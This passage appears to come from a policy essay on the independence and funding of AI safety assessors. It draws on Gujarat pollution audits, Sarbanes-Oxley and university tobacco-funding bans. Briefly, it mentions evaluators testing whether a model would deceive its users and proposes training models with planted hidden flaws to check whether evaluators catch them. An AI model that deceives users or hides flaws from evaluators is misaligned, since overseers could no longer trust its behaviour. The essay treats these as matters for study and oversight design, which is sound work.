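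Tying a company's contribution to its spending is a good idea because the company couldn't cut it in response to a bad report, but this works only if the company has to pay. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, perhaps by expanding its safety fund, though that fund has since dwindled. A voluntary pool prevents a company from punishing a particular assessor, but companies can still stop contributing.

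A fund could also assign assessors at random. Few groups can evaluate the most advanced models, and some specialize in weapons or deception, so the fund could limit each draw to groups qualified for the task. It would also have to pay for enough computing time, or the assessors, like Gujarat's auditors, would receive a fee too small for the tests they were supposed to run.

The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI. An inspector in Gujarat could arrive unannounced, put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. An AI evaluator needs the company to provide an account, and perhaps an escort, so the company knows about the check and can decide what the evaluator sees. It may also have changed the model since the first test. If two good teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, there may be no measurement that settles the question.

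A fund could solve part of this problem by requiring the company to preserve the version of the model that the first team tested, so that a second team can test it too. It could also train a model to have a hidden flaw and see which evaluators find it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper with a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Planted flaws would at least let a fund pay evaluators for accuracy on a sample of their work.

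None of these changes would give assessors access to a company's files. Gujarat's plants faced closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they didn't submit an audit, so they could not simply refuse to be assessed. As long as AI companies decide who gets access and on what terms, even an assessor with independent funding has to please them.

### Laws on independent assessors

Measures lawmakers are discussing in 2026 include California's auditor registry, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed FRONTIER Act. How much protection any such law gives depends mostly on who picks the assessor, who pays, and what the company must hand over.

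A registry can keep out unqualified assessors, but it may not stop qualified ones from filing false reports. Before the experiment in Gujarat, auditors already needed official certification, which they had to renew every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. False reports were still common, because the plant paid the auditor and could choose a more agreeable one next time. If companies can hire anyone on an official list of AI auditors, they will also be able to choose agreeable ones.

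American financial regulation is not an encouraging precedent. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under new oversight, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it.

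Anthropic holds that funding for assessors should eventually be pooled or public. This is a welcome position from a company that currently chooses its own evaluators, but "eventually" sets no date. Public money would remove the company's financial influence over assessors, but it would also make them depend on a government that may be the company's customer or, as has happened with Anthropic, its opponent in court.

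### Should anyone exclude interested funders?

If money from an interested funder is hard to make safe, universities could bar all their researchers from taking it. Callender notes that Harvard's school of public health banned tobacco funding in 2002 and its medical school did so in 2004. The University of California's Senate Council rejected a similar ban in 2007 by 43 votes to 4, largely because members thought it would violate academic freedom.

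Callender thinks such bans can be compatible with academic freedom. Academic freedom took its modern American form partly in response to the case of Scott Nearing, an economist who lost his job at the University of Pennsylvania in 1915 after campaigning against child labor, which several trustees' business interests relied on. Callender finds it awkward that a principle meant to protect scholars from corporate pressure now protects corporate funding. He points out that nobody owes a researcher money from a particular source, and that universities already restrict research in other ways. Some refuse classified projects because their staff could not share the results.

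His argument applies to industries that deliberately mislead the public about science, as he thinks tobacco and fossil fuel companies have done. He accepts that a drug company's interests can coincide with those of researchers and patients. Nobody has found documents showing that AI companies have run a comparable campaign, so the case for banning all their money is weaker. The case is much stronger for banning a company's money from assessments of its own products, where sponsorship bias like that in medicine is most likely.

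A general ban would remove a lot of research funding. The Alignment Project would lose OpenAI's contribution, which is enough for about 12 average grants, and the fairness program would lose Amazon's half of its funding. If the ban extended to donors that hold or have held stakes in AI companies, or whose main backers do, it could remove about three-quarters of the philanthropic money Manifund expects in 2026. A ban on defense money would end university work on containing AI agents, even though that work might also benefit civilian users. Civilian governments currently spend far too little to replace this funding, and some of the researchers who lost grants would probably take jobs at AI companies, where they would have less independence than before.

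Excluding company money from product assessments and keeping it at arm's length for other research seems a better compromise, though someone would still have to decide which research to fund.

### Why agenda bias survives

Existing safeguards work best against the influence of corporate grants to academics. A professor can disclose the grant, rely on the university to protect publication, and keep a salary that the company doesn't pay. If the money comes through AISI or NSF, the company also doesn't choose who receives it. The same safeguards do little to protect the company's own safety staff, or an evaluator who needs the company's records.

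The rules that let universities publish fundamental research are a strong safeguard for defense-funded researchers, but they don't cover classified work or stop the Pentagon from canceling a project. Large donors face the fewest formal limits. Long grants and caps on a single donor's share of funding would help their grantees, but both are voluntary, and the groups that most need a cap are the least able to give up the money.

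Nearly all these safeguards protect people who already have funding. They don't help a researcher whose question no funder likes, because that researcher has no contract to improve or grant to disclose. Even if OpenAI supported the Alignment Project for ten years without influencing a single decision, and every grantee could publish freely, there would still be more money for alignment research than for finding out whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, because OpenAI chose which fund to support.

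Unrestricted money helps because a group can spend it on questions the donor never considered, but the donor has usually chosen the group for its interests. Open competitions also help, as they did for the Air Force, provided the judges will fund ideas they don't already favor. Arm's-length funding lets someone other than the donor choose the questions. AISI may choose better than OpenAI would, but it is a government body with its own view of which risks matter, and a researcher who disagrees will still have to find other funding.
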